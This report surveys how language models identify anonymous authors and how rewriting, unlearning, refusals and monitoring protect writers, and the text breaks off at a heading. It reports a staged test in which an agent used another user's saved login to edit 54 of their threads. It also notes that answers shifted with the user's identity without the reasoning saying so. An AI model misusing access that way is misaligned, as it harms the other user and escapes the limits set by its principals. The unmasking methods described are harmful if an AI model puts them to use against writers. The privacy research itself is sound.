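Suppose a developer replaces one user's name with the same code number in all 1,000 of their comments. A model can still learn that one person wrote them, and a single comment that mentions the old username could link them all to that name. Using a different code for each comment would avoid this. But other users may address the person by name in their replies, and a model could also link the comments if many of them mention the same unusual job.

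Removing names also makes a model less useful, because it needs them to answer questions about who wrote a poem or proposed a theory. A developer might therefore remove forum usernames but keep the bylines of journalists and novelists, who would remain easy to recognise. OpenAI says it reduces the amount of personal information in its training datasets, but does not mention usernames.

The benefit of this filtering is still an inference. A direct test would train two models on the same comments, one with usernames and one without, and compare how often each could identify who wrote new comments.

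### Unlearning a person

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. One common method trains the model a little further to minimise this quantity:

$$L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}$$

$L_{\text{forget}}$ is the model's prediction error on the text it should forget, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is its error on other text. Minimising the expression raises the first error while keeping the second low. Much of the knowledge survives if the constant $\lambda$ is too small, and the model loses unrelated abilities if it is too large.

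The evidence so far gives little reason to rely on unlearning to protect privacy. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. According to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a model may pass the standard tests and still reveal the information it was meant to forget when someone rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role. *PrivUn* (2026) describes "shallow forgetting" of private data and cites earlier work in which storing a model's weights at lower precision, a routine way to make it cheaper to run, brought back supposedly forgotten knowledge.

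Making a model forget a person is harder than making it forget a single fact, because information about a real person may be spread across their own posts, other people's replies, news articles and photographs. TOFU, a widely used test, avoids part of this problem by using invented authors, so researchers know exactly which training examples are about each author. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) extends the problem to models that process images as well as text.

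Passing such tests would not show that a model had stopped recognising someone's writing. It might be unable to say where a person worked but still name them when given a page of their prose. Researchers would need to test it on new texts by that person, at a high reasoning effort. Extra reasoning helps models name people they have learned little about, so in a test that allowed little reasoning, weak knowledge could look like no knowledge.

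### How memory features work

A memory feature stores facts about a user and reuses them in later conversations, usually without changing the model's weights. Products differ in the details, but a typical system works like this:

1. During or after a conversation, a model picks out facts that may be useful later, such as the user's job or a preference for short answers.
2. The software saves them as notes in the user's account or, with some coding tools, in files on the user's computer.
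3. When the user starts another conversation, the software adds the notes, or an index of them, to the prompt. If there are too many notes, it can use embeddings to find those most relevant to the user's message.
4. The model reads this material along with the message and adapts its answer.

If someone asks for help with a job application, the assistant's search of its saved notes might retrieve those about their degree and last employer but leave out one about their diet. Some systems also retrieve the user's past messages, which preserve their writing style as well as facts about them.

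Deleting a note keeps it out of later prompts, which is an advantage over knowledge in a model's weights, but the same fact may remain in an old conversation or another note. Users can also prevent notes from accumulating, for example with ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, which neither use existing memories nor create new ones.

### What a stored profile could expose

A stored profile could connect activities that a user wants to keep apart. For example, someone might use one chatbot account for signed work emails and an anonymous blog about their employer. If the chatbot has stored the employer's name or a favourite phrase from the emails, it might include either in a draft blog post. Anyone else who uses the account could also ask the chatbot what it has stored about the account's owner.

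Profiles might also link separate accounts. If the notes in two accounts describe a nurse in the same small town with the same rare illness, both accounts probably belong to one person. Such notes resemble the summaries of personal details that Lermen and colleagues had to extract from years of posts. A provider or thief with access to the notes could skip that step and search for a match immediately. These risks are inferred from how memory works and from the attacks on chat logs, and researchers have not observed such leaks.

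In experiments reported in *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), agents worked for one user while holding another user's login details in memory. One agent logged into the other user's account and edited 54 of that user's discussion threads, even though the stored details were tagged as that user's.

The wording of the record made a large difference. An agent using a DeepSeek model first tried the other person's login details in 32 of 35 runs when the record named no owner, in 25 when it named the owner, and in 5 when it also included a caution. Labelling a memory with its owner's name therefore doesn't reliably stop an agent from using it for someone else, though these were staged tests and don't measure how often real products mix up their users.

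### Account details that reach the model

The clearest observed leak in an authorship test came from account information. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, quoted its user's email address. The model might have recognised the user's writing anyway, but the researchers could no longer tell from its answer.

The explanation comes from *User awareness in frontier models*, a study they cite, which the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that Claude Code put users' email addresses into the model's prompt if they were signed in to an Anthropic account, but not if they paid through the programming interface. A model may also find the user's name in a folder name, memory files or the settings of Git, a program for tracking changes to code.

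Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the names and professional backgrounds of famous people, as if they were its users, and asked for information about them. The model recalled specific public achievements for 61 to 71% of them. Its answers were less certain when it had only an email address. Because these people were famous, the result doesn't show how much a model would recall about an ordinary user. But a model can repeat a name from its prompt without any other information about the person.

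The user's apparent identity also affected unrelated answers. When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude Sonnet 5's confidence that it would act as it had just said it would was 1.4 percentage points lower on average. For one Anthropic researcher, the difference was 5 points. The visible reasoning in the study's main tests mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials, though Anthropic provides only summaries of this reasoning, so some mentions may be missing. An answer could therefore depend on an email address without mentioning it.

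Desai and colleagues still used Claude Code for a few tests where knowing the account holder was unlikely to matter, including the comparison of reasoning efforts on Reddit. This seems reasonable, since an unrelated person's email address doesn't help identify a Reddit user and might even suggest a wrong answer.

### Why informal tests can mislead

Many people have tested a chatbot by pasting in their own writing and asking who wrote it. A chatbot that knows who the user is can guess correctly without recognising their style, because people who ask this question often paste in their own work.

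If one in five people who ask the question are testing their own writing, the initial odds that the user is the author are 1 to 4. By Bayes' theorem, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12 raises those odds to 3 to 1. Reaching the same odds from one to a million, as in the earlier example of naming an author, takes a ratio of about 3 million. At that example's rate of evidence per token, the model would need about 50 tokens of text in the first case and about 300 in the second.

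Turning off memory may not be enough, because a private chat can still include preferences the user has written for the chatbot. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author of 125 words about a television series, although she had turned memory off and used Incognito mode. She got the same result when she took the stronger precaution of using the programming interface, and so did a friend on his own computer. ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different writer.

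These checks make leaked account details an unlikely explanation for Piper's result. But a commenter in *Claude knows who you are*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested that a thousand people might try such a test and only the ten who succeeded would report it. A better test would include dozens of writers and count the failures. It would also use texts by other people, to see whether the chatbot wrongly attributes them to the account holder.

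### Personalisation without a person's style

Removing identifying details from a user's stored writing might protect privacy but could also make a chatbot worse at writing in that person's voice. Arefin and Hammad tested this in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs* (September 2026), using the tweets of 250 people from a public dataset. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 each person's past tweets and asked it to paraphrase another tweet in the same style.

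They then had Claude rewrite the past tweets in formal prose and remove personal details, cultural references and niche interests. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the results and flagged some for a second rewrite. Claude used these neutral versions to paraphrase the same 250 tweets again.

Two other models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each of Claude's paraphrases with a version written by a person and chose the one that better suited the user's original tweets. The table shows how often they chose Claude's.

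| Past tweets given to Claude | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.8% | 42.6% | 49.7% |
| Neutral version | 3.6% | 22.4% | 13.0% |

The same two models classified 94.8% of the neutral versions as keeping the meaning of the original tweets. When Claude was given the original tweets, five of 15 postgraduate students preferred its version, seven preferred the human version and three chose both. When Claude was given the neutral version, 14 preferred the human version and one chose both. The students appear to have judged only one example in each condition, so this test adds little to the main result.

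The 49.7% is weaker evidence of good imitation than it looks because the two judges agreed on only 53% of individual cases, about as often as if they had guessed at random. The large fall with neutral tweets is more convincing because it appeared with both judges, but the experiment made some of it almost inevitable. Claude was told to match a profile that was now in formal prose, and the judges compared its answers with informal tweets. A test with no profile would have shown how much of the fall came from imitating the wrong style.

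Arefin and Hammad conclude that the features that make writing sound personal also make its author identifiable. That is plausible, but they measured only the loss of personalisation, not whether anyone could identify the users before or after the rewriting. Claude removed all the slang that the researchers had flagged, but 48.4% of the neutral profiles still contained details of the person's life, down from 81.6%. An investigator who relied on those details might still identify some of the users.

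Some kinds of personalisation don't need a sample of the user's writing. A chatbot can remember that someone wants short answers or uses metric units without storing anything that reveals their style. Personalisation conflicts most with anonymity when users want the chatbot to write as they do.

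## Rewriting text to hide its author

Authorship obfuscation means rewriting a text so that its author is harder to identify. The new version should also keep the original meaning and read naturally. Arefin and Hammad neutralised people's tweets before giving them to a chatbot, and writers can do the same to their own work before they publish it, by hand or with software.

A rewrite should hide the author, keep the meaning and read well, but these aims conflict. Replacing every post with the same polite sentence would hide everyone and read well but lose the meaning, while correcting only the spelling would keep the meaning but hide very little. Researchers therefore try to measure all three. They run an attribution method on the text before and after rewriting, and compare the meaning of the two versions using embeddings or human ratings. For readability, they often use perplexity, which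 measures how badly a language model predicts the text. Garbled prose has a much higher perplexity than fluent, ordinary prose.

### Disguise by hand and by early software

Small changes could defeat some early attribution methods. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, a 2023 survey, describes a 2006 experiment in which Kacmarcik and Gamon altered the Federalist papers. A standard method had identified the right author, but changing 14 words per thousand reversed its conclusion.

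Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial stylometry*, studied whether people could disguise their writing without software. Their collections contain texts by 57 people, some of whom tried to hide their own style and some of whom imitated another writer. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) reports that both tactics greatly reduced the accuracy of every attribution method, and that only one method stayed above chance. The methods also attributed the imitations to the writer being imitated. Disguise may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, since people writing for an experiment may be harder to recognise even when they disguise nothing.

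Later methods rewrite text automatically. Mutant-X, from 2019, makes altered copies of a text, keeps those that stay close to the original meaning and are hardest for an attribution program to attribute, then alters them again. JAMDEC, from 2024, extracts keywords from a text, uses a small language model to write many new versions around them and filters out the bad ones. StyleRemix, also from 2024, adjusts separate elements of style, such as how formal a text is.

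### Asking a model to paraphrase

Today the easiest method is to ask a chatbot for a paraphrase. Desai and colleagues tested this on most of their collections. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, telling it to make the author's style less identifiable and keep the content. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors. The table gives the percentage they named correctly, averaged over the two rewrites.

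| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41 | 16 | 41 | 15 |
| Reddit comments | 17 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Public reviews | 21 | 15 | 24 | 15 |
| Stories | 20 | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Papers | 35 | 31 | 32 | 25 |

Paraphrasing removed more than 60% of the correct identifications of private reviews but only about a tenth of Opus 5.5's correct identifications of papers. The figure for reviews is less likely to hold for other people, because only six reviewers wrote all 398 of them. Paraphrasing probably had little effect on identifying papers because it keeps the technical content, and these papers also kept their citations. The ECHO study of peer reviews similarly found that heavy rewriting removed much of the evidence from style but hardly any from content.

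Rewriting did the least to hide well-known writers. Opus 5.5 correctly identified who wrote 32 of the 34 stories by people it rated very familiar, and it still identified an average of 27.5 after rewriting. Rewording a story can leave its author's usual characters and subjects in place.

The test may overstate how well rewriting hides an author, because it left out Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in the study, and its instructions did not mention that the texts had been rewritten.

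### Using a profile of the writer's style

A paraphrase changes wording indiscriminately and can leave a writer's strongest habits in place. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to target those habits. A model reads five texts by the writer and describes their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. It then rewrites new texts with instructions to suppress what it described.

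The researchers trained one classifier on the original writing of ten bloggers and another on that of nine people who reviewed businesses on Google. They used F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, to measure how well the classifiers could attribute rewritten texts. The similarity score compares the embeddings of the original and rewritten texts, with 1 meaning identical. All rows use a small Llama model except the last, which uses MiniCPM3, a small Chinese model.

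| Version | Blogs: F1 | Blogs: similarity | Reviews: F1 | Reviews: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 1.00 | 76.8 | 1.00 |
| Plain paraphrase | 36.6 | 0.75 | 29.4 | 0.79 |
| Neutral style, no profile | 24.1 | 0.69 | 22.6 | 0.75 |
| Style profile | 26.0 | 0.70 | 20.8 | 0.71 |
| Style profile, MiniCPM3 | 49.5 | 0.82 | 47.9 | 0.89 |

With Llama, the profile lowered F1 by 61% on blogs and 73% on reviews, and the text stayed fluent. Asking for a neutral style without a profile worked about as well. Khan and colleagues argue that the profile helps preserve information, but it did so only slightly on the blogs, and on the reviews the neutral version was closer to the original.

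The choice of model mattered far more. MiniCPM3 kept more of the original text but hid its author much less effectively, lowering F1 by only 26% on blogs and 38% on reviews. Some of the apparent privacy gain from any of these methods may therefore come from lost content, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also had only nine or ten candidates for each text, so it is weak evidence about large pools of candidates.

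### Rewriting against an attacker's guesses

Instead of describing a writer's habits, a program can find out what gives the writer away by attacking the text itself. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, built a loop around the kind of inference they had demonstrated a year earlier:

1. An attacker model reads the text and guesses personal details, such as the writer's age or city, with its reasons.
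2. A second model receives those guesses and rewrites the passages behind them, making them vaguer or removing them.
3. The attacker model reads the new version and tries again.
4. The loop ends when the attacker can no longer guess the details, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Ordinary anonymisation software looks for names, places and numbers. It can miss a remark about walking past a famous half-time show after final exams, which reveals a city and a year without naming either. Masking only some of the clues can also be useless. If someone mentions being nine when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now, either remark is enough to work out their age, so both must be hidden.

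The team tested the loop on 426 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the labelled details correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's commercial software had masked them. After three rounds of the loop, with GPT-4 in both roles, it guessed 45.3%, and after five rounds 41.6%. Five rounds of rewriting without the attacker's guesses protected people less than two rounds with them.

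Specific details were easier to hide than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 guessed the right city in 1.3% of cases and the right country in 46%. After the commercial masking, it guessed the right city in 24.6%. Some of the remaining guesses relied on stereotypes. For example, a comment about shades of lipstick led the model to guess that the writer was a woman, even after all direct references to the writer's sex were removed.

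In a separate test, 50 people rated anonymised texts from 1 to 5 for readability and for how well they preserved the original meaning. When the ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the loop scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for meaning, and the commercial software scored 0.38 and 0.47. The loop's score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

This loop protects against someone matching personal facts. Staab and colleagues deliberately excluded writing style, and they measured guesses about attributes, not whether anyone could identify the person.

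Zhang and Zhang applied a similar idea to style. Their SALA agent compares news articles using measured features, and it can report which features made a journalist recognisable. A model then uses that report to rewrite the article. With one target journalist, SALA's F1 fell from 0.827 to 0.762 after a plain paraphrase and to 0.561 after the guided rewrite. A method with no ability to recognise the journalist would score about 0.5. When SALA searched its database of journalists, the true author was among its top three for 15.6% of original articles, 3.5% of paraphrases and 1.2% of guided rewrites.

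These are large improvements, but the test used the same system to guide the rewriting and to try to identify the author afterward. A different method might use clues that SALA does not measure.

### Differentially private rewriting

The methods so far offer no guarantee, because a better attacker may always appear. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard first developed for databases, limits what any attacker can learn. A rewriting method $M$ that makes random choices meets the standard if, for any two original texts $x$ and $x'$ and any output $y$:

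$$\Pr[M(x) = y] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') = y]$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, determines how strong the guarantee is, with smaller values giving more privacy. Dividing both sides of the formula by its last term shows that it caps the likelihood ratio, which Mosteller and Wallace used, at $e^\varepsilon$. With an epsilon of 1, a reader who initially thought two possible originals equally likely could end up favouring one by at most 2.7 to 1, whatever method or computer they used. With an epsilon of 25, the cap is about 72 billion to 1, more than enough to single out one person on Earth.

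When epsilon is small, the rewritten text can keep hardly any of the original's meaning, because the privacy guarantee applies to every pair of texts. Even a recipe and a resignation letter must be almost equally likely to produce the same output.

DP-Prompt, a method from 2023, shows how this works in a language model. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score. DP-Prompt clips the scores to a range of width $w$, divides them by a constant $T$ called the temperature, and picks a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. For a text of $n$ tokens, the total budget is:

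$$\varepsilon = \frac{2wn}{T}$$

For a 100-token text and a total budget of 25, $w/T$ must be 0.125. The most likely token is then at most $e^{0.125}$, or 1.13, times as probable as the least likely one, so the output is close to a random string of words. Readable text needs a much larger budget, which makes the formal guarantee very weak.

The formal guarantee covers the worst case, so actual protection can be better than epsilon suggests. Khan and colleagues measured the actual protection on their blogs. At an epsilon of 25, F1 fell from 66.5 to 7.1, about what guessing would give, but perplexity rose from 41 to 8,770. At 100, F1 was back up to 58.1, and perplexity was still 928. One blog post with several parts came out as a single sentence. On the shorter Google reviews, an epsilon of 100 produced fluent text, but F1 was 61.7, so most of the protection was gone. No setting they tried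 both hid the authors well and kept the blogs readable.

Some experiments described as differentially private also leave out clipping. Without it, the scores have no fixed range, so the privacy guarantee no longer holds.

### Attackers who adapt

Most tests of obfuscation use an attacker who learned each candidate's style from original texts and doesn't know that anyone has rewritten the anonymous one. A real attacker may know, and can run the same rewriting program on the candidates' known work to learn how it changes each person's style. For example, if the program splits every sentence at its semicolons, text by a writer who used many semicolons will have many short sentences instead. An attacker looking for semicolons would miss this writer, but one who had trained on the program's output might not.

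In *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognise 15 bloggers, using 80 posts from each, and tested it on 20 more posts from each. It was right 76.7% of the time on the original posts, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. They then rewrote the test posts with Mutant-X and with DS-PAN, which simplifies sentences by fixed rules.

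| What the attacker trained on | Accuracy on DS-PAN posts | Accuracy on Mutant-X posts |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Output of both programs | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Output of the program the writer used | 68.6% | 75.7% |

Mutant-X seemed to be the stronger defence against an unprepared attacker, but it gave almost no protection against one who knew about it. An attacker who knew only that the writer had used one of the two programs could recover most of the lost accuracy.

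Newer methods have protected authors better against classifiers retrained on rewritten text, though researchers have rarely run this test. When Khan and colleagues retrained their classifier on rewritten Google reviews, its F1 rose from about 21 to 35. That is still less than half the original score of 77, but rewriting clearly protected authors less than the main result suggested.

An attacker may also be able to tell when a writer has used AI. In a test by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 81% of texts that used a person's ideas but were written or edited by a model. When a model had written the whole text, Fable 5.2 almost always named the right company if it was Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but it rarely named the exact version. If it can also identify the company whose model rewrote a human text, which the study did not test, an attacker could work out whose model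 to imitate when preparing training examples.

### Many texts by one person

A rewrite that protects a single post may fail when the same account publishes many. Suppose each rewritten post still favours its true author over the average candidate by 2 to 1. That is weak evidence, and in a pool of 10,000 people one such post is nearly worthless. But if the evidence from 16 posts is independent, the ratios multiply:

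$$2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

This turns initial odds of 1 to 9,999 into odds of about 6.6 to 1 in favour of the author. Real posts are not fully independent, so the evidence grows more slowly. Even so, random variation tends to cancel out across posts, while a consistent habit remains. In a study of unaltered Reddit comments, the true author was among an attacker's top eight candidates 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16.

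Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, designed a method for this problem. It chooses the rewrites of an account's posts together:

1. A model condenses each post into a less specific version.
2. Another model writes several new posts from that version in different styles.
3. The program discards the half that are closest in style to the original.
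4. It divides the account's posts into two sets and chooses one candidate for each post, so that the sets don't look like the work of one person.

For the last step, the program turns each set into a single embedding and looks for candidates with a low value of:

$$\alpha \, s_{\text{partner}} - (1 - \alpha) \, s_{\text{crowd}}$$

Here $s_{\text{partner}}$ is the similarity between the two sets from the same account, $s_{\text{crowd}}$ is the similarity to the nearest sets by other people, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The program therefore makes a person's writing less similar to their other writing and more similar to other people's.

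In the main test, an attacker received one rewritten set of posts from an account and had to find the same account's other set among those of 250 accounts. The score, calculated as in the STEB benchmark, depends on how high the attacker ranks the right account. Always ranking it first gives 100, and guessing gives about 2.4. With one Reddit post in each set, the attacker scored 2.2 against the new method, no better than guessing. With 16 posts in each set, the attacker scored 39.8 against the best version of the new method, 54.7 against JAMDEC and 92.7 against KiP, a model trained to hide authors. On blogs with 16 posts in each set, the attacker ranked the right account in the top eight 61% of the time with the new method, 84% with JAMDEC and 94% with KiP.

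The new method is clearly better than rewriting each post separately. It beat the other two methods both against LUAR, the embedding model used in its own selection step, and against an attacker that counted short sequences of characters. But its protection is incomplete, although it would have appeared complete in tests on single posts alone.

The attacker in that test linked one set of rewrites to another, which would not reveal an author's name. In a harder task, the attacker had to match journalists' rewritten tweets to their published news articles. With the most protective version, the attacker's first choice among 500 journalists was right only 1.2 to 1.3% of the time, about six times the rate expected by chance.

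Ma and colleagues used only automatic scores to measure how well the rewritten text kept its meaning, and they called for tests against stronger attackers who adapt. They also warned that making a person's writing more like other people's could lead an attacker to blame someone with a similar style. The method is also awkward for individuals to use because it works on a whole collection of posts at once, while most people publish one post at a time and can't replace the old ones.

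### Sharing other people's writing

An organisation that wants to release a collection of texts doesn't have this difficulty, since it holds all the texts. Universities, for example, have large archives of course forum posts that would help researchers build teaching software, but privacy rules often prevent universities from releasing them, even with students' names removed.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, tried to replace each student's individual style with the typical style of similar students. Their system, SEAMS, reduces a post to a list of its points and a template of its structure. It then finds 20 posts in a similar style and divides them into five groups, with no student in more than one group. A model writes one version of the post using each group's examples, so no student's examples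 can influence more than one version. SEAMS averages the style embeddings of the five versions, adds random noise and releases the version closest to the result.

The researchers tested SEAMS on questions from a large American university, posts from Stanford's online courses and posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In all three collections, three attribution methods, including LUAR, were worse at identifying authors from the rewrites than from the originals. The rewrites also remained useful for training classifiers, which lost at most 1.8 points on tasks such as detecting confusion when trained on them instead of the real posts.

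SEAMS borrows its structure from differential privacy but offers no formal guarantee, as Li and colleagues state. It also does not remove names. On the university's posts, several simpler methods hid the authors better than SEAMS did, but their output sounded less like student writing.

That trade-off is hard to avoid. In one test, people read an original post and two rewrites, then chose the rewrite that sounded more like the original writer. They preferred SEAMS to each of three other methods about 67 to 71% of the time. This is good for preserving realistic student language, but an attribution program might use the same resemblance to identify the writer.

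### Everyday editing with AI

Many people now have a chatbot polish their writing for reasons unrelated to privacy. If millions of writers use the same few models, this editing may remove many of the differences between them that attribution relies on.

The best evidence here comes from the detector labels in the study by Desai and colleagues. The commercial detector Pangram sorted texts into human, mixed and AI-written. These are the percentages for which Fable 5.2 named an author:

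| Pangram's label | Public reviews | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 45 | 85 |
| Mixed | 24 | 41 |
| AI-written | 4 | 13 |

Mixed texts were about half as likely to reveal their authors as human ones. This is only a correlation, and the human group had just 34 papers. People who use AI may also be less well known or write about less distinctive subjects. The paraphrasing test, which compared versions of the same text, is better evidence that rewriting itself has an effect, but it used a model told to hide the author. Ordinary polishing changes less. In the ECHO study, light correction left most of the measured stylistic evidence in place.

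Routine AI editing may make people somewhat less distinguishable by style, but it leaves their opinions, expertise and personal details in the text. It also doesn't change posts they wrote before they started using AI, which a model may already have learned from. A person whose public writing had always gone through the same AI editor would give future models less of their own style to learn. But unedited prose could become more distinctive as fewer people publish it.

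### What rewriting costs the writer

The most obvious drawback is the loss of the writer's voice. In the test by Khan and colleagues, rewriting Google reviews lowered their perplexity from 99 to 53, meaning the new versions were more predictable than the originals. This loss matters much more in a personal essay than in a complaint to a landlord.

Rewriting can also change what a text means. In an example that Khan and colleagues present as a success, a blogger mentions an article about "human stupidity", which the rewrite changes to "human behavior patterns". The topic is similar, but the joke and the opinion are gone. The two versions would probably have similar embeddings, so automatic measures of meaning can miss such changes. A whistleblower or a patient describing symptoms would need to check every sentence, and might then put back details or phrases that the program had removed.

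Stronger disguises can damage the text more. *Tuning for TraceTarnish* (2025) describes a chain of programs that translates a text between languages and then paraphrases it. The chain weakened the author's style but made the text less coherent, so the plan was to add a language model to improve the output. In a later version, Dilworth has a model rewrite the text repeatedly, taking on a new persona each time, though each rewrite could also change the meaning.

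A writer who uses an online chatbot sends the provider the original draft, often from an account in their own name. The rewrite may hide the author from readers, but the provider could match the published version to the draft. Both of those projects therefore use a model that runs on the writer's own computer. *Tuning for TraceTarnish* gives another reason to run the model locally, which is to prevent anyone from training future models on the drafts.

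Writers can realistically run a model on their own computers. Khan and colleagues used a Llama model with 3 billion weights, which is small enough for many laptops. Staab and colleagues found that a 70-billion-weight Llama model, which needs a much more powerful computer, removed personal details almost as well as GPT-4 did. Smaller models found fewer of the clues, so a writer who uses one to keep a draft private may have to find more of them by hand.

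## What model developers and platforms can do

Rewriting protects only the people who do it, and it doesn't change anything they have already published. AI companies, websites and organisations that release text can protect many writers at once.

### Refusing to name an author

The most direct control is for a model to refuse to say who wrote a text. Of the models Desai and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused most often, but still on fewer than 2% of texts through the programming interface. That figure includes requests that Anthropic blocked. Anthropic blocked 24 requests to Fable 5.2, 20 of them for public peer reviews.

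The same model refused far more often in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where it gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments (26%), compared with 14 (1%) through the programming interface. Desai and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can already make their models refuse more often. They told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing.

They also compared the two routes on 500 public reviews and 500 Reddit comments, using the same instructions for both. The samples included extra texts by writers the model knew well.

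| Texts and route | Right names | Wrong names | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, programming interface | 134 | 308 | 58 |
| Reviews, Claude Code | 97 | 87 | 316 |
| Reddit, programming interface | 181 | 299 | 20 |
| Reddit, Claude Code | 145 | 146 | 209 |

For reviews, Claude Code gave 72% fewer wrong names but only 28% fewer right ones. For Reddit comments, it gave 51% fewer wrong names and 20% fewer right ones. Refusals therefore did more to prevent false accusations than to keep writers anonymous. With a different set of instructions, Claude Code gave 63% fewer right names for reviews and 86% fewer for Reddit comments. Refusals can protect anonymity, but how well they do so depends heavily on how someone asks.

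Refusals could also become less common as models become more accurate, which is when anonymous writers need the protection most. When Fable 5.2 explained a refusal, it usually mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person. Of its 268 written refusals for reviews in Claude Code, 221 mentioned this harm, 135 mentioned the reviewer's anonymity and 76 mentioned privacy (many gave several reasons). On Reddit, 185 of 199 mentioned naming the wrong person and only 42 mentioned privacy. The risk depends on whether these stated reasons reflect what drives the refusals.

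Refusals also don't stop people from using other companies' models, including those they can download and run themselves. This limitation matters more for identifying people through web search than for naming the author of a single text. The one downloadable model in the study was bad at naming authors, but two downloadable models were among the best in Wen and Li's web search test.

### What the usage policies prohibit

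Anthropic has the most specific rule. Under its *Usage Policy*, customers may not "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies.

This rule depends on the user's purpose. Someone who is only curious about who writes a blog doesn't clearly break it, but might break Anthropic's separate rule against violating privacy rights. A stalker and a curious reader could send the same request, so neither the model nor the company can always detect when a user is breaking the rule.

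OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including by profiling them or by collecting or distributing their private information without permission. The policies do not mention anonymous authors, but a name that a blogger has kept secret would probably count as private information. They also ban harassment and inferring sensitive attributes about people.

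Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans violating people's privacy rights and tracking or monitoring them without their consent. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

None of these documents shows how much unmasking the rules prevent. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but Anthropic bans accounts for many reasons, including use from countries it does not serve.

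### Monitoring for misuse

Companies can also look for misuse after a model has answered. Anthropic monitors use of its products and may warn, restrict or ban users who break its rules. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, including privacy violations.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that such monitoring can stop the kind of matching they demonstrated. Their process summarises a person's posts, searches for similar summaries and ranks the results. Businesses routinely do the same things, as when a recruiter summarises CVs and ranks the applicants. A user can make each request without mentioning an anonymous account or asking for anyone's identity.

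Misuse is harder to detect reliably because it is rare. Suppose 100 of every 10 million conversations are attempts to unmask someone, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 real attempts and about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Human reviewers would have to read thousands of private conversations to find the real attempts, which would itself intrude on users' privacy.

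A company might do better by looking at everything an account does. In the experiment with split Reddit histories, the ranking step alone took about 37,500 comparisons between proposed matches, and an account making that many comparisons of strangers' profiles would stand out. But a shop merging its customer records might look similar, and someone looking for only one person would need far fewer requests. Lermen and colleagues did not test any form of monitoring.

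Their argument about effort is still a good reason to try refusals and account bans. If anonymity used to depend on the work needed to break it, these measures restore some of that work. They would not stop a government or an organised fraudster, but they might stop an angry author who pastes a bad review into a chatbot to find out who wrote it. Desai and colleagues counted how often models refused, but those counts don't show how many people would give up after a refusal.

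### Legitimate uses

A complete ban on identifying authors would also stop useful work. Literary scholars study books whose authorship is in doubt, such as the Oz novel published under L. Frank Baum's name but probably written by Ruth Plumly Thompson. Investigators may need to know whether one person wrote hundreds of fake reviews, and a university may need to know whether a student wrote their own essay. Someone who receives anonymous threats has a strong reason to want the sender's name.

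Anthropic allows some of this work. Its rules on surveillance do not prohibit journalism, content moderation or fraud checks that people have agreed to, unless they are used for a banned purpose. When AI is used to recommend a finding of academic misconduct, Anthropic requires that a qualified person review the recommendation and that the student be told AI was involved. It bans using its models to decide or suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest.

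A model usually can't check whether a user is really a journalist or a fraud investigator. Developers could instead approve users in advance. Anthropic already lets some people working in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, and OpenAI grants selected partners exceptions to some of its rules. A similar scheme for authorship research would help established scholars and investigators, but probably not someone who had just received an anonymous threat.

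Developers could instead have a model compare texts that the user supplies, which is what most scholars and plagiarism investigators need, but refuse to name a private person from a single unsigned text. This would not protect an employee whose manager asks the model to compare a leaked memo with staff emails.

### Limiting access to posts

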